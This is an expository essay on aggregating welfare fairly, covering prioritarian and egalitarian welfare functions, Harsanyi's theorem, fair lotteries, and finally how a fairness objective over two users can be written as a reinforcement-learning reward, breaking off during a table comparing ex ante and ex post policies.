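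The two views are easier to tell apart when the choice does not affect someone. Suppose Lena's level is the same in A and B. Adding the square root of her level to both scores cannot change which is higher, and neither can multiplying both products by her level, if it is positive. Broome describes another function, which multiplies together the two levels in every pair of people and adds the products. It also satisfies the Pareto and transfer principles when levels are positive, but Lena's level can change how it ranks A and B.

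| Lena's level | Square roots: A, B | Product: A, B | Sum of pairwise products: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.58, 5.47 | 20, 25 | 32, 35 |
| 4 | 6.58, 6.47 | 80, 100 | 68, 65 |

When Lena is at 1, the pairwise function favours B, and when she is at 4, it favours A. Broome uses this difference to define the Priority View. An ordering is strongly separable if the levels of unaffected people never influence the ranking. He calls an ordering prioritarian if it is strongly separable and satisfies the transfer principle, strong Pareto and impartiality. On this definition leximin is prioritarian, although no real-valued function represents it.

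The definition also explains why sums of concave functions are so common. Adler notes in *Well-Being and Equity* that separability, the transfer principle and continuity together lead to such a sum, and he favours Atkinson's version. He thinks it also fits the idea that fairness is a matter of people's separate claims, an idea he uses to defend the transfer principle.

Whether unaffected people should matter is disputable. If Ruth and Karl live on one island and Lena on another, it seems odd for a doctor treating Ruth and Karl to have to find out how Lena is doing. But equality is a relation between people, so someone who cares about it for its own sake should expect Lena's welfare to matter.

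### Levelling down

Parfit's main argument against valuing equality in itself is the levelling-down objection. If Ruth's welfare falls from 10 to 2 and Karl's stays at 2, the inequality disappears and nobody gains. An egalitarian must say that this is better in one respect. Parfit also gives the example of blinding everyone who can see. The egalitarian must say that this would make the world better in one way, even though it would not help the blind, and many people find that absurd.

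The square-root, product and Gini functions satisfy the strong Pareto principle, so they all rank (2, 2) below (10, 2). The objection therefore does not show that any of them ranks levelling down as an improvement. Rescher's effective average sometimes does, because it can rise when the best-off person loses and nobody gains.

An egalitarian may reply that only the overall verdict matters, and that levelling down is always worse overall. Parfit (2012) thinks we should still reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better or worse, even if its final rankings are acceptable. His objection seems right for a moral theory, which is supposed to explain why outcomes are good, but it has less force against a welfare function used only to rank outcomes.

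Temkin accepts that a world where everybody is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, though far worse overall. Others find this absurd, but he thinks their objection depends on the principle that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He points out that many people reject this principle in other cases. For example, they think it worse for the wicked to flourish than to fare badly, even if their flourishing harms nobody. Most prioritarians also think that a benefit of a given size improves an outcome more when it goes to someone worse off, so they already accept that the value of a change depends on more than how much people gain.

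This weakens the argument from levelling down but doesn't refute it. A prioritarian can reject Temkin's principle about the size of improvements and still hold that nothing is better in any respect unless somebody gains.

Broome argues that the levelling-down objection does not distinguish between the two views. Levelling down raises none of the terms in the pairwise function, just as it raises none of the square roots. Any welfare function can be written as total welfare minus a measure of the badness of inequality, where that measure is the total minus the function's score. Levelling down reduces this measure, so on Broome's account a prioritarian must also admit that it makes the outcome better in one respect.

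His formula does not work as stated. With the square-root function, it gives C an inequality of 12 − 4.90 = 7.10 and B one of 5.53, although everyone in each outcome is equally well off. The argument works better if we subtract from the total the equal equivalent multiplied by the number of people. The badness of inequality is then zero in B and C and about 1.53 in A, and levelling A down to (2, 2) removes it. Parfit could still reply that this figure is only a by-product of caring about people at low levels. Broome answers that it is a mathematically necessary feature of the view, not a side effect. But a prioritarian need not value every necessary feature of the view, so the dispute is about why outcomes rank as they do, not about the ranking itself.

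### Weights by rank

In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes relative prioritarianism, a view between these two. She gives more weight to people who are worse off than others, as the Gini function does, but denies that inequality is bad in itself.

Buchak begins with a general point about judging a whole by its parts. Two engineers may measure the strength of each link in the same way but disagree about whether a chain is as strong as its average link or its weakest. The second engineer thinks we learn more about the chain from its weakest link. She doesn't think uneven links are bad in themselves, or that a link becomes weaker when its neighbours are strong.

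Similarly, Buchak holds that the welfare of a society's worse-off members is a better indication of how well the society is doing than the welfare of its better-off members. Karl's 2 units are worth the same to him whatever Ruth has, but they count for more in the overall score because he ranks below her. Under the Gini weights, the 2 units that both people have count in full, and the 8 more that only Ruth has count for a quarter each, so A scores 2 + 8/4 = 4.

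The chain analogy does more to show that the view is coherent than that it is true. A chain breaks at its weakest link, which is a physical reason to give that link more weight. Buchak says the connection between a good society and its worse-off members is conceptual, but someone who thinks a good society is one with high average welfare can deny it. Her argument also doesn't determine the weights. B ranks above A only if Karl's weight in A exceeds 5/8, and the analogy doesn't establish whether it does.

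She has a stronger argument about measurement. Suppose we know only that someone ranks (6, 6) above (10, 2). A prioritarian may say that the 4 units would benefit Karl and Ruth equally but count for more if they go to Karl, who is worse off. A utilitarian may reply that we mismeasured their welfare, and that a person benefits more from going from 2 to 6 than from 6 to 10. If we relabel each level with its square root, the prioritarian's function becomes the utilitarian's plain sum. Prioritarians therefore need a way to measure welfare that does not depend on how much it contributes to the overall good, as Broome also argues. Buchak avoids this difficulty because her weights depend on each person's rank, and with enough comparisons between distributions we can in principle distinguish the effect of those weights from the shape of the welfare scale.

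Her view gives up separability in return for this. In an example with Ann, Bob and Cecil, Cecil's level is the same in both options. The scores below use weights of 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off.

| Cecil's level | Ann 125, Bob 200 | Ann 100, Bob 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,275 | 1,250 |
| 0 | 575 | 600 |

When Cecil is at 150, Ann is the worst off and her extra 25 units count heavily. When he is at 0, she ranks in the middle, and Bob's extra 100 units outweigh her 25. This happens even if Cecil has never heard of Ann or Bob.

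Buchak replies that what is best for Ann and Bob as a group is a different question from what is best for all three, and only the second answer can depend on Cecil, because he belongs only to the larger group. She accepts that we then have to decide whose good to promote, and compares this to conflicts between what is good for a family and what is good for a country. The reply removes the contradiction, but a government using her function could still reach different decisions about the same two people depending on whom it counts.

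A critic may also object that relieving hunger is urgent regardless of how the hungry person's welfare ranks against other people's. Buchak agrees that a sandwich does more for a starving person than for a well-fed one, but says this is because the starving person gains more welfare. She asks us to compare the starving person's gain with an equal gain for the well-fed person, such as a large pay rise and a cure for an ailment. If the starving person's gain still seems more important, she suggests applying rank weights to a concave function of welfare, which combines her view with Parfit's.

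### What the welfare scale must provide

These functions require different information about welfare. As before, we can find out what a function requires by changing the welfare numbers and checking whether its ranking stays the same.

| Change to the numbers | Square roots | Product | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C, A, B | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Double everyone's | C, A, B | C, B, A | C, B, A |
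| Add 3 to everyone's | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| Subtract 1.5 from everyone's | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Multiply Ruth's by 10 | A, C, B | C, B, A | A, C, B |

Moving the zero of the welfare scale can change how both the square-root and product functions rank A and B, so these functions need a meaningful zero, such as a life with no welfare on balance. The Gini function does not, because adding the same amount to every level adds that amount to every score. Buchak counts this in favour of rank weights, since it is unclear where the zero of welfare lies. Some concave functions, such as −*e*^(−*w*), don't need a meaningful zero either, because adding a constant to everyone's welfare leaves the ranking unchanged. But the size of the unit matters for −*e*^(−*w*), which ranks B above A on the original numbers and A above B if we divide every number by ten.

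The product has the opposite strength. It can rank A, B and C even if nobody can compare Ruth's units with Karl's, because multiplying all her numbers by 10 multiplies every score by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. It responds only to proportional changes in each person's welfare, measured from that person's zero. Going from B to A doubles Ruth's welfare and reduces Karl's to 40 per cent, so the product falls by a fifth (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). In bargaining, the zero can be what each person would get if they failed to agree, but the zero for a whole life is much harder to find.

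The product also fails when levels are not positive. If Karl is at 0, no gain to Ruth raises the score. If both are at −3, the product is 9, higher than the 4 they would score if both were at 2.

A separate danger is confusing welfare with money. Parfit stipulates that each extra unit in his examples gives roughly the same benefit however well off the recipient is, which is not usually true of income. Sattinger (2019) describes Hugh Dalton's measure of inequality as one minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. In the earlier example, where welfare is the square root of income, this is about 0.29 for incomes of 100 and 0, although the loss comes entirely from the diminishing value of money.

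Atkinson's measure doesn't assume a particular utility function, so when economists apply it to incomes, ε can reflect both the diminishing value of money and a moral priority for the worse off. Suppose welfare is the square root of income and the social objective is the sum of the square roots of welfare. The objective is then the sum of the fourth roots of income, so ε is 0.75 for income but 0.5 for welfare. Applying 0.75 directly to welfare would count the diminishing value of money twice and rank B above A instead of below it.

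### Whether this is a third aim

Someone who wants both a large total and an equal distribution may feel that these functions replace her two aims with a third, since a sum of square roots measures neither. Temkin says that giving priority to the worse off is not a concern for equality. Parfit presents the Priority View as a single principle that can replace the principle of utility, whereas an egalitarian needs at least two principles.

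This is a fair description of what prioritarians value, but a person with two aims can use the same function to record the rates at which she trades one aim for the other, as Barry's indifference curves do for equity and efficiency. Using the function this way doesn't commit her to a third aim, because the rates only describe how she weighs the two she has.

The rate at which total welfare is traded for equality need not be constant. For two people, the Gini function is equivalent to subtracting half the gap from the total, so closing the gap by one unit is always worth half a unit of total welfare. With the square-root function, the rate depends on the two people's welfare levels. Starting from (6.5, 5.5), making the two equal is worth a loss of up to 0.25 units per person under the Gini function, but only about 0.01 under the square-root function. Someone who thinks small inequalities hardly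 matter therefore has a reason to choose the square-root function, even if she and a supporter of the Gini function agree about A, B and C.

A single score does hide which aim was outweighed. With square roots, (10, 1.72) has an equal equivalent of about 5, the same as B. Karl is much worse off in (10, 1.72), and a person who chose it might think she owed him something. She can record the mean and the inequality alongside the score, but she doesn't need them separately to rank the outcomes.

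The reply requires her to have definite rates. If she finds every value of ε from 0.5 to 1 acceptable, she can rank C first, but she has no ranking of A and B for a function to represent. Choosing 0.7 would rank B above A, but that would be a new decision rather than a record of judgements she already had.

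## Fair outcomes and fair chances

The welfare functions in the previous section rank outcomes that are certain, but many questions of fairness involve chance. Suppose Ruth and Karl both need a drug and there is only one dose. A doctor can give it to Ruth or toss a coin for it. The toss produces neither more welfare nor a more equal result, yet many people think it is fairer. A scalar objective that guides the doctor therefore has to score lotteries as well as outcomes.

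The standard method is expected utility, which gives each outcome a number and scores a lottery by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Such scores can represent any ranking of lotteries that satisfies the four conditions described earlier. Independence is the condition that is hardest to reconcile with fairness. It requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare, even when they tie. The usual defence is that if the third lottery comes up, both mixtures give the same thing, and if it doesn't, the original comparison still holds.

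### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used expected utility to argue that the overall good is a sum. Broome states the premises in terms of what is better for people rather than what they prefer:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the conditions of expected utility.
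- The overall ranking of lotteries also satisfies them.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

The last premise is called the ex ante Pareto principle because it compares people's prospects before the draw. Harsanyi's theorem is that, given these premises, the overall utility of a lottery is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

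Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for the two-person case that shows why individual welfare is summed. Suppose Ruth and Karl could each receive a benefit.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, both people get their benefits on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, only Ruth gets hers on heads and only Karl gets his on tails.
2. Each person has an even chance of a benefit in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good for each of them. By ex ante Pareto, they are equally good overall.
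3. Their average overall utilities are therefore equal. If we set the utility of nobody benefiting at zero, the utility of both benefiting equals the utility of Ruth alone benefiting plus the utility of Karl alone benefiting.
4. When only Ruth's benefit varies, ex ante Pareto makes the overall ranking of lotteries match the ranking for her. Two expected-utility scales for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit, so her contribution to the sum is a fixed multiple of her own utility. The same is true of Karl.

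According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later writers have proved the theorem in several other ways.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark point out in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Karl's utility numbers describe his prospects equally well if they are all halved, but his weight must then double to keep the overall ranking the same. Impartiality can require equal weights only after someone has decided how Karl's scale compares with Ruth's.

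The theorem leaves the weights open, but an objective that satisfies its premises can't use the Gini function or the sum of pairwise products as its utility for outcomes, because neither adds up separate contributions from each person. Whether it can use a sum of square roots depends on how utility relates to welfare.

### Whether utility measures welfare

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem shows only that overall good is a sum of utilities. These utilities are numbers that represent a ranking of lotteries, and they need not measure how well off anybody is.

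Suppose Ruth and Karl are equally averse to risk, and each finds a certain welfare level of 4 exactly as good as an even chance of 16 or 0. Utility can then be the square root of welfare, since √4 = 2 and the average of √16 and √0 is also 2. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum adds the square roots of their welfare, which ranks C = (6, 6) above A = (10, 2). If they instead find a certain 8 exactly as good as an even chance of 16 or 0, utility is proportional to welfare and A and C tie, so the theorem is consistent with either ranking.

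Harsanyi replied that these utilities do measure welfare, because they show how much importance a person attaches to various goals. Broome thinks this reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "utility", which the theory defines only by its role in ranking lotteries. He also finds it implausible that risk to welfare is never bad in itself. If the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends on philosophy, one hour for certain may well be better for her than an even chance of two hours or none.

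Broome offers a better argument for Harsanyi's position. He suggests that one quantity of welfare is greater than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. Suppose a guaranteed outcome is better for Karl than an even gamble between something better and something worse. The possible loss then outweighs the possible gain, so we might conclude that the loss is the larger quantity. This argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse simply because it is risky. But Harsanyi's theorem shows that the same utilities also determine how gains to Karl weigh against losses to Ruth. A scale that works for both comparisons is a more plausible measure of welfare, although a prioritarian can still propose another.

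Greaves goes further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calling the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues, tentatively, that before the 1940s words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. People could agree that Karl was better off at one level than another, but there was no fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the idea precise by using lotteries. This is a good defence of his claim to have supported utilitarianism, but it won't persuade someone who already measures welfare in another way, such as by counting good hours, and wants to know how to distribute it.

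Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer the objection in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* without assuming that utility measures welfare. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, measured independently of lotteries, and suppose that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Moving one unit of welfare from Ruth to Karl leaves the total unchanged, so Ruth's loss must cancel Karl's gain in the sum of weighted utilities. This must hold whatever levels they start from, which is possible only if each unit of welfare adds the same amount to a person's utility at every level. Utility is therefore welfare measured with a different zero and unit.

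This result shows that anyone who accepts the premises must be exactly as averse to inequality between people as to risk within one life. A utilitarian therefore can't treat risk to a person's welfare as bad in itself. Someone who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare must judge each person's prospects by the expected square root of their welfare. The result does not show that anyone should be a utilitarian, and Fleurbaey and Mongin do not claim that it does.

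The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve reject that match because when Karl risks a loss for a gain, both are his, but when Ruth gains and Karl loses, a question of fairness arises between them. Broome agrees that the match is surprising, but replies that anyone who rejects it has to say which of three plausible premises is false, and that Otsuka and Voorhoeve appear to accept all three.

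### Diamond's example

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) rejected the premise that the overall ranking should satisfy expected utility. His example compares giving a benefit to one person for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets it. Later writers added a toss in which either both people get the benefit or neither does. In the table, 1 is the welfare of someone who gets the benefit and 0 is the welfare of someone who doesn't.

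| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Ruth expects | Karl expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth for certain | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| One winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Someone who cares about fair chances prefers "One winner" to "Ruth for certain". Someone who cares about equal results prefers "Shared fate" to "One winner", because "One winner" always leaves one person with less than the other.

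A welfare function can deal with lotteries in two ways. An ex post objective scores each possible welfare list and then averages the scores. An ex ante objective first works out each person's expected welfare and then scores the list of expectations. The functions from the previous section give these results:

| Lottery | Square roots, ex post | Square roots, ex ante | Gini function, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
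| Ruth for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One winner | 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Shared fate | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

With square roots, the ex post objective gives all three lotteries the same score. One winner always leaves one person at 1 and the other at 0, which scores 1, and Shared fate has an even chance of scoring 2 or 0, which averages 1. Any other concave function also produces a tie, because the sum counts each person's results separately, so it makes no difference whether Ruth and Karl win together. The ex ante objective gives both tosses √½ + √½, or about 1.41, and gives Ruth for certain only 1. The ex post Gini function scores Shared fate above the other two lotteries, but gives the same score to tossing a coin for one benefit and handing it to Ruth.

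These ties do not result from a poor choice of function. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, independence implies that replacing half the chance of (1, 0) with an equal chance of (0, 1) makes no difference, so One winner and Ruth for certain are equally good. Ex ante Pareto implies that One winner and Shared fate are equally good, because each person has the same prospects in both. A preference for fair chances therefore conflicts with independence, and a preference for equal results over unequal ones conflicts with ex ante Pareto when both options give each person the same chances.

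The preference for Shared fate is the less secure of the two. If the benefit is a drug that Ruth and Karl each need to survive, there is an even chance that both die under Shared fate, while one of them is sure to live under One winner. Many people would then choose One winner, even if they prefer equality when the stakes are lower.

### When everyone prefers the gamble

An ex post objective can rank one option below another even when it gives everyone higher expected welfare. For example, a coin toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9) gives each person an expected welfare of 4.5, but an ex post objective that gives enough weight to equality ranks it below a certain (4, 4).

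| Option | Ruth expects | Karl expects | Square roots, ex post | Square roots, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 |

Each person expects more welfare from the toss, but the ex post sum of square roots is higher for (4, 4). If a prospect's value to a person is her expected welfare, ranking (4, 4) above the toss violates ex ante Pareto. If Ruth and Karl are as averse to risk as the square root implies, the toss is worse for both of them and there is no violation. The conflict arises only when the objective's degree of inequality aversion differs from people's aversion to risk in their own lives.

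The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts this drawback. Broome reports that Rabinowicz weighs a person's possible gains and losses one way when judging what is better for her and another way when judging what is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Matthew Adler among the others who keep the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but drop it for lotteries.

A strong argument supports them. Someone who knew the coin would land heads would be choosing between (4, 4) and (9, 0), and someone who knew it would land tails would be choosing between (4, 4) and (0, 9). The sum of square roots is higher for (4, 4) in both cases, so it would be odd to prefer the toss only because one doesn't know how the coin will land. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's *Decide as you would with full information!*, which Greaves cites, states this principle in its title. The ex ante sum of square roots violates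 it by ranking the toss above (4, 4), by 4.24 to 4, even though the result would rank below (4, 4) whichever way the coin landed.

A defender of ex ante Pareto can reply that full information changes the moral situation. Once we know that Ruth will win, Karl has a complaint against the toss, but beforehand the toss is in his interest as much as hers. This reply is persuasive when both people would choose the toss for themselves, but less so when the stakes rise. An ex ante objective is indifferent between (50, 50) for certain and a toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100), even though the toss is sure to leave someone with nothing. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) similarly observes that giving Harsanyi's impartial chooser an equal chance of being anyone treats people equally beforehand but does not protect them from extreme inequality afterwards.

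Ex ante Pareto is also less convincing when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Karl must choose between a certain (5, 5) and a bet that gives the winner 9 and the loser 0, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects 8.1 from the bet, so both prefer it, but it is certain to reduce total welfare from 10 to 9. Greaves mentions an objection of this kind by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about the facts deserve less deference. A utilitarian can accept this objection, but it doesn't apply to the toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9), where everybody knows that the chances are even.

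*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an objective that keeps expected utility and nearly satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle must be close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Such an objective therefore can't gain much fairness by violating ex ante Pareto only slightly. The sum of square roots illustrates how large the violations can be when people are neutral about risk. Raising the prize from 9 to 15.9 gives each person an expected level of 7.95, almost twice as much as in (4, 4), but the ex post sum still ranks (4, 4) higher.

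### A reason to toss again

Ex ante objectives have a different problem. If we add the square roots of each person's expected welfare, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 1, but an even chance of either scores 1.41. Independence rules out ranking a mixture of two equally good outcomes above both. Mixing can even reverse a ranking. (1.01, 0) scores slightly higher than (0, 1), but if we mix each of them equally with (1, 0), the mixture containing (0, 1) scores 1.41 and the other only about 1.

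Now suppose the doctor tosses the coin and Ruth wins. If he scores his options from scratch, giving her the drug scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.41, so he should toss again. The same is true after every later toss, so nobody ever gets the drug.

He would even give up part of the benefit for another toss. If a new toss reduces the benefit from 1 to *c*, each person expects *c*/2, and these expectations together score √(2*c*). This is higher than the score for stopping, which is 1, whenever *c* is greater than ½. If each toss loses 40 per cent of the remaining benefit, he will therefore keep tossing, and after five more tosses less than 8 per cent of the benefit will be left.

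The obvious answer is that Karl has already had his chance. The doctor should choose a plan before the first toss and carry it out, because the plan was fair and tossing again would take away what Ruth has fairly won. This is how people usually treat lotteries, and it stops the repeated tossing. But the doctor's objective must then take into account the history of the decision as well as the welfare lists that are still possible. Facing a choice between (1, 0) and a toss, he has to give Ruth the drug if he has already tossed the coin and toss it if he hasn't.

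### Including the procedure in the outcome

If history matters, we can include it in the description of the outcome, as Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) does with Diamond's example. "Ruth gets the drug because the doctor picked her" and "Ruth gets the drug after a fair toss" are different outcomes, since Karl suffers an unfairness only in the first. The One winner lottery therefore no longer contains the outcome that Ruth for certain produces, so preferring the lottery does not violate independence.

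The arithmetic can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose that being passed over without a chance costs Karl ½ a unit of welfare, and that losing a fair toss still costs the loser ¼, because he ends up with less than someone whose claim was no stronger. With utility equal to welfare, the lotteries become:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth for certain | (1, −½) | (1, −½) | ½ |
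| One winner | (1, −¼) | (−¼, 1) | ¾ |
| Shared fate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The expected total is now higher with fair chances and with equal results, and it gives no reason to toss again. If Ruth wins the first toss and the doctor tosses again, she could lose something she had fairly won. If that loss lowers her welfare by ½, the second toss has an expected total of 0.625, below the 0.75 from giving her the drug.

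Without some limit, redescribing outcomes can make any pattern of choice consistent. Someone whose preferences run in a circle could say that having X after turning down Y is a different outcome from having X after turning down Z. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That seems to be the right kind of limit, and unfairness to Karl is a much better candidate for such a difference than an arbitrary difference in what one turned down. But it means that we have to decide what fairness requires before we know which outcomes independence applies to, so we can no longer use independence to test our judgements about fairness.

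Expected utility theory also requires a ranking of every lottery over outcomes, including those certain to produce a single outcome. If the description of an outcome includes the coin toss, one of these lotteries is certain to produce "Ruth gets the drug after a fair toss that Karl could have won". No doctor could offer that lottery, because if Ruth is certain to get the drug, Karl never had a chance. We can still assign the lottery a number, but it is hard to know what judgement the number would represent.

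The rescue also assumes that unfairness makes Karl's life go worse, even if he never finds out. Someone who thinks Karl is no worse off can still lower the score for an unfair procedure, but then Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies, and maximizing the objective will sometimes mean choosing an option that is worse for everyone. If unfairness does count as a loss of welfare, the objective remains a plain sum, and balancing fairness against other benefits is mostly a matter of deciding how large that loss is.

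### Mixing the two standards

A different way to get the same ranking is to score a lottery both ex ante and ex post and average the two scores. With the Gini function, the results are:

| Lottery | Ex ante | Ex post | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth for certain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One winner | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is still a scalar objective in one sense, since every lottery gets one number. But that number is no longer the average of the scores for the lottery's possible results. The one-winner lottery scores 0.375, although each of its results would score 0.25 if it were certain.

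The mixture has the drawbacks of both methods, but in a milder form. After Ruth wins, another toss scores 0.375 times the remaining benefit, so the doctor would give up as much as a third of the benefit to toss again, compared with half under the ex ante square roots. The mixture can also rank an option above one that is better for everyone, and can rank a gamble above a sure alternative even when it ranks every possible result of the gamble below that alternative. Suppose the sure alternative is (4, 4), which scores 4, and people are neutral about risk.

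| Toss | Each person expects | Score of the toss | Score of either result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) or (0, 9) | 4.5 | 3.375 | 2.25 |
| (12, 0) or (0, 12) | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

The mixed objective rejects the toss for 9, which both people would prefer. It accepts the toss for 12, even though it would rank either outcome below (4, 4). Changing the weights on the two scores changes where these conflicts occur. The only way to remove one kind of conflict is to give one standard all the weight, which leaves the other kind.

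Someone who thinks that fair chances and fair results both matter may accept these drawbacks, since she would expect to sacrifice some of one for the other when they conflict. But she has to choose their relative weight, as well as a degree of inequality aversion for each.

### Giving up expected utility

Diamond responded by dropping expected utility for the overall ranking but keeping it for individuals. According to Broome, the philosopher David McCarthy has developed this into a consistent ex ante version of the priority view. Its supporters can argue that expected utility is a theory of how one person should weigh her own risks, and need not apply to a ranking that has to be fair to several people. For one person, an even chance of two equally good things is no better than having one of them for certain, but an even lottery between two people gives Karl a chance he would otherwise lack.

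That is a good reason to doubt independence, and it doesn't require treating unfairness as a hidden loss of welfare. But there is still pressure to toss again, so the view needs a rule about plans and past chances. It must also give up statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better however the uncertainty resolves. The ex ante objective violates this principle because it ranks a toss between (9, 0) and (0, 9) above (4, 4), although both possible results are worse than (4, 4).

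Statewise dominance looks much weaker than expected utility, and many people who doubt independence would want to keep it. But *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives expected utility for the overall ranking from statewise dominance and its other axioms, in a setting where the number of people can vary. It derives the additive form from a dominance condition on individual prospects, without assuming that each person has a complete ranking of lotteries. Rejecting independence alone is therefore not enough to avoid the additive form, though a critic can still reject one of the other axioms.

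## When the objective is a reward added up over time

So far, each objective has scored a finished outcome or a lottery over outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems, an agent is scored one step at a time. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. Designers often multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step that has passed, so later rewards count for less.

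The standard methods also assume that the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Earlier events affect the reward only if the state contains a record of them.

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If he is right, anyone who wants both high total welfare and a fair distribution can write that aim as a reward.

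### Two users and four steps

Suppose an agent serves either Ruth or Karl at each of four steps, and the person served gains 1 unit of welfare. Total welfare is 4 whatever the agent does. The agent's designer wants to maximize the product of the two people's totals, as in the Nash welfare function. If the environment has only one state, the reward can depend only on the action, so let it be *a* for serving Ruth and *b* for serving Karl.

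| Services to Ruth | Services to Karl | Product | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4*a* |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3*a* + *b* |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2*a* + 2*b* |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | *a* + 3*b* |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4*b* |

If *a* is larger than *b*, the agent does best by always serving Ruth. If *b* is larger, it does best by always serving Karl, and if they are equal, all five rows tie. No choice of *a* and *b* makes the 2–2 split the only best one. Fixed values of *a* and *b* also can't reproduce the sum of the square roots of the two totals, which adds up over people but not over time, because a person's first service adds 1 to the score and the second adds only 0.41.

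The designer has more options if the state includes the step number. She can give a reward of 1 for serving Ruth at steps 1 and 3, 1 for serving Karl at steps 2 and 4, and nothing otherwise. Alternating then earns 4 and is the only optimal plan. But serving Ruth twice and then Karl twice earns 2, while serving Ruth three times and then Karl once earns 3. These rewards make one fair plan optimal, but they don't match the designer's ranking, which puts every 2–2 split above every 3–1 split.

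Other rewards that depend on the step and the action don't help. To give every 2–2 order the same sum, the extra reward for serving Ruth instead of Karl must be the same at each step. The sum then rises or falls by the same amount each time Ruth is served instead of Karl, as it did with one state.

The solution is to record in the state how many services each person has already had, and to make the reward at each step the change in the product of those counts. If Ruth has had *r* services and Karl *k*, serving Ruth raises the product from *rk* to (*r* + 1)*k*, so the reward is *k*. The reward for serving Karl is *r*.

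| Step | Agent serves | Totals afterwards | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Karl | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ruth | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Karl | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |

The rewards sum to 4, the final product. The rewards from any other sequence also sum to its final product, because the product starts at zero and each reward is the latest change in it. Serving Ruth twice and then Karl twice earns 0, 0, 2 and 2, and serving Ruth three times and then Karl once earns 0, 0, 0 and 3.

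This works only without discounting. With a discount factor of ½, serving Ruth twice and then Karl twice scores 0.75, but serving Karl once and then Ruth three times scores 0.875, even though the second plan's product is lower. The designer can avoid this by giving the whole product as the reward at the last step, so that the discount reduces every plan's score by the same proportion.

### Chance and timing

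If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, each person can expect 2 services, so the product of their expected totals is 4. The expected product of their actual totals is lower because the split may be uneven. A 2–2 split has probability 6/16 and product 4, a 3–1 split in either direction has probability 8/16 and product 3, and a 4–0 split in either direction has probability 2/16 and product 0. The expected product is therefore (6 × 4 + 8 × 3)/16 = 3.

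This is also the best an agent can do if it can't remember past services or tell which step it is on. If it serves Ruth with probability *p* every time, the expected product is 12*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 3 when *p* is ½.

The two calculations correspond to ex ante and ex post judgement. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish both from a third method, which applies the welfare function to each step separately and then adds the results.

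| Policy | Product of expected totals | Expected product of totals | Sum of each step's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Toss once and always serve the winner | 4 | 0 | 0 |

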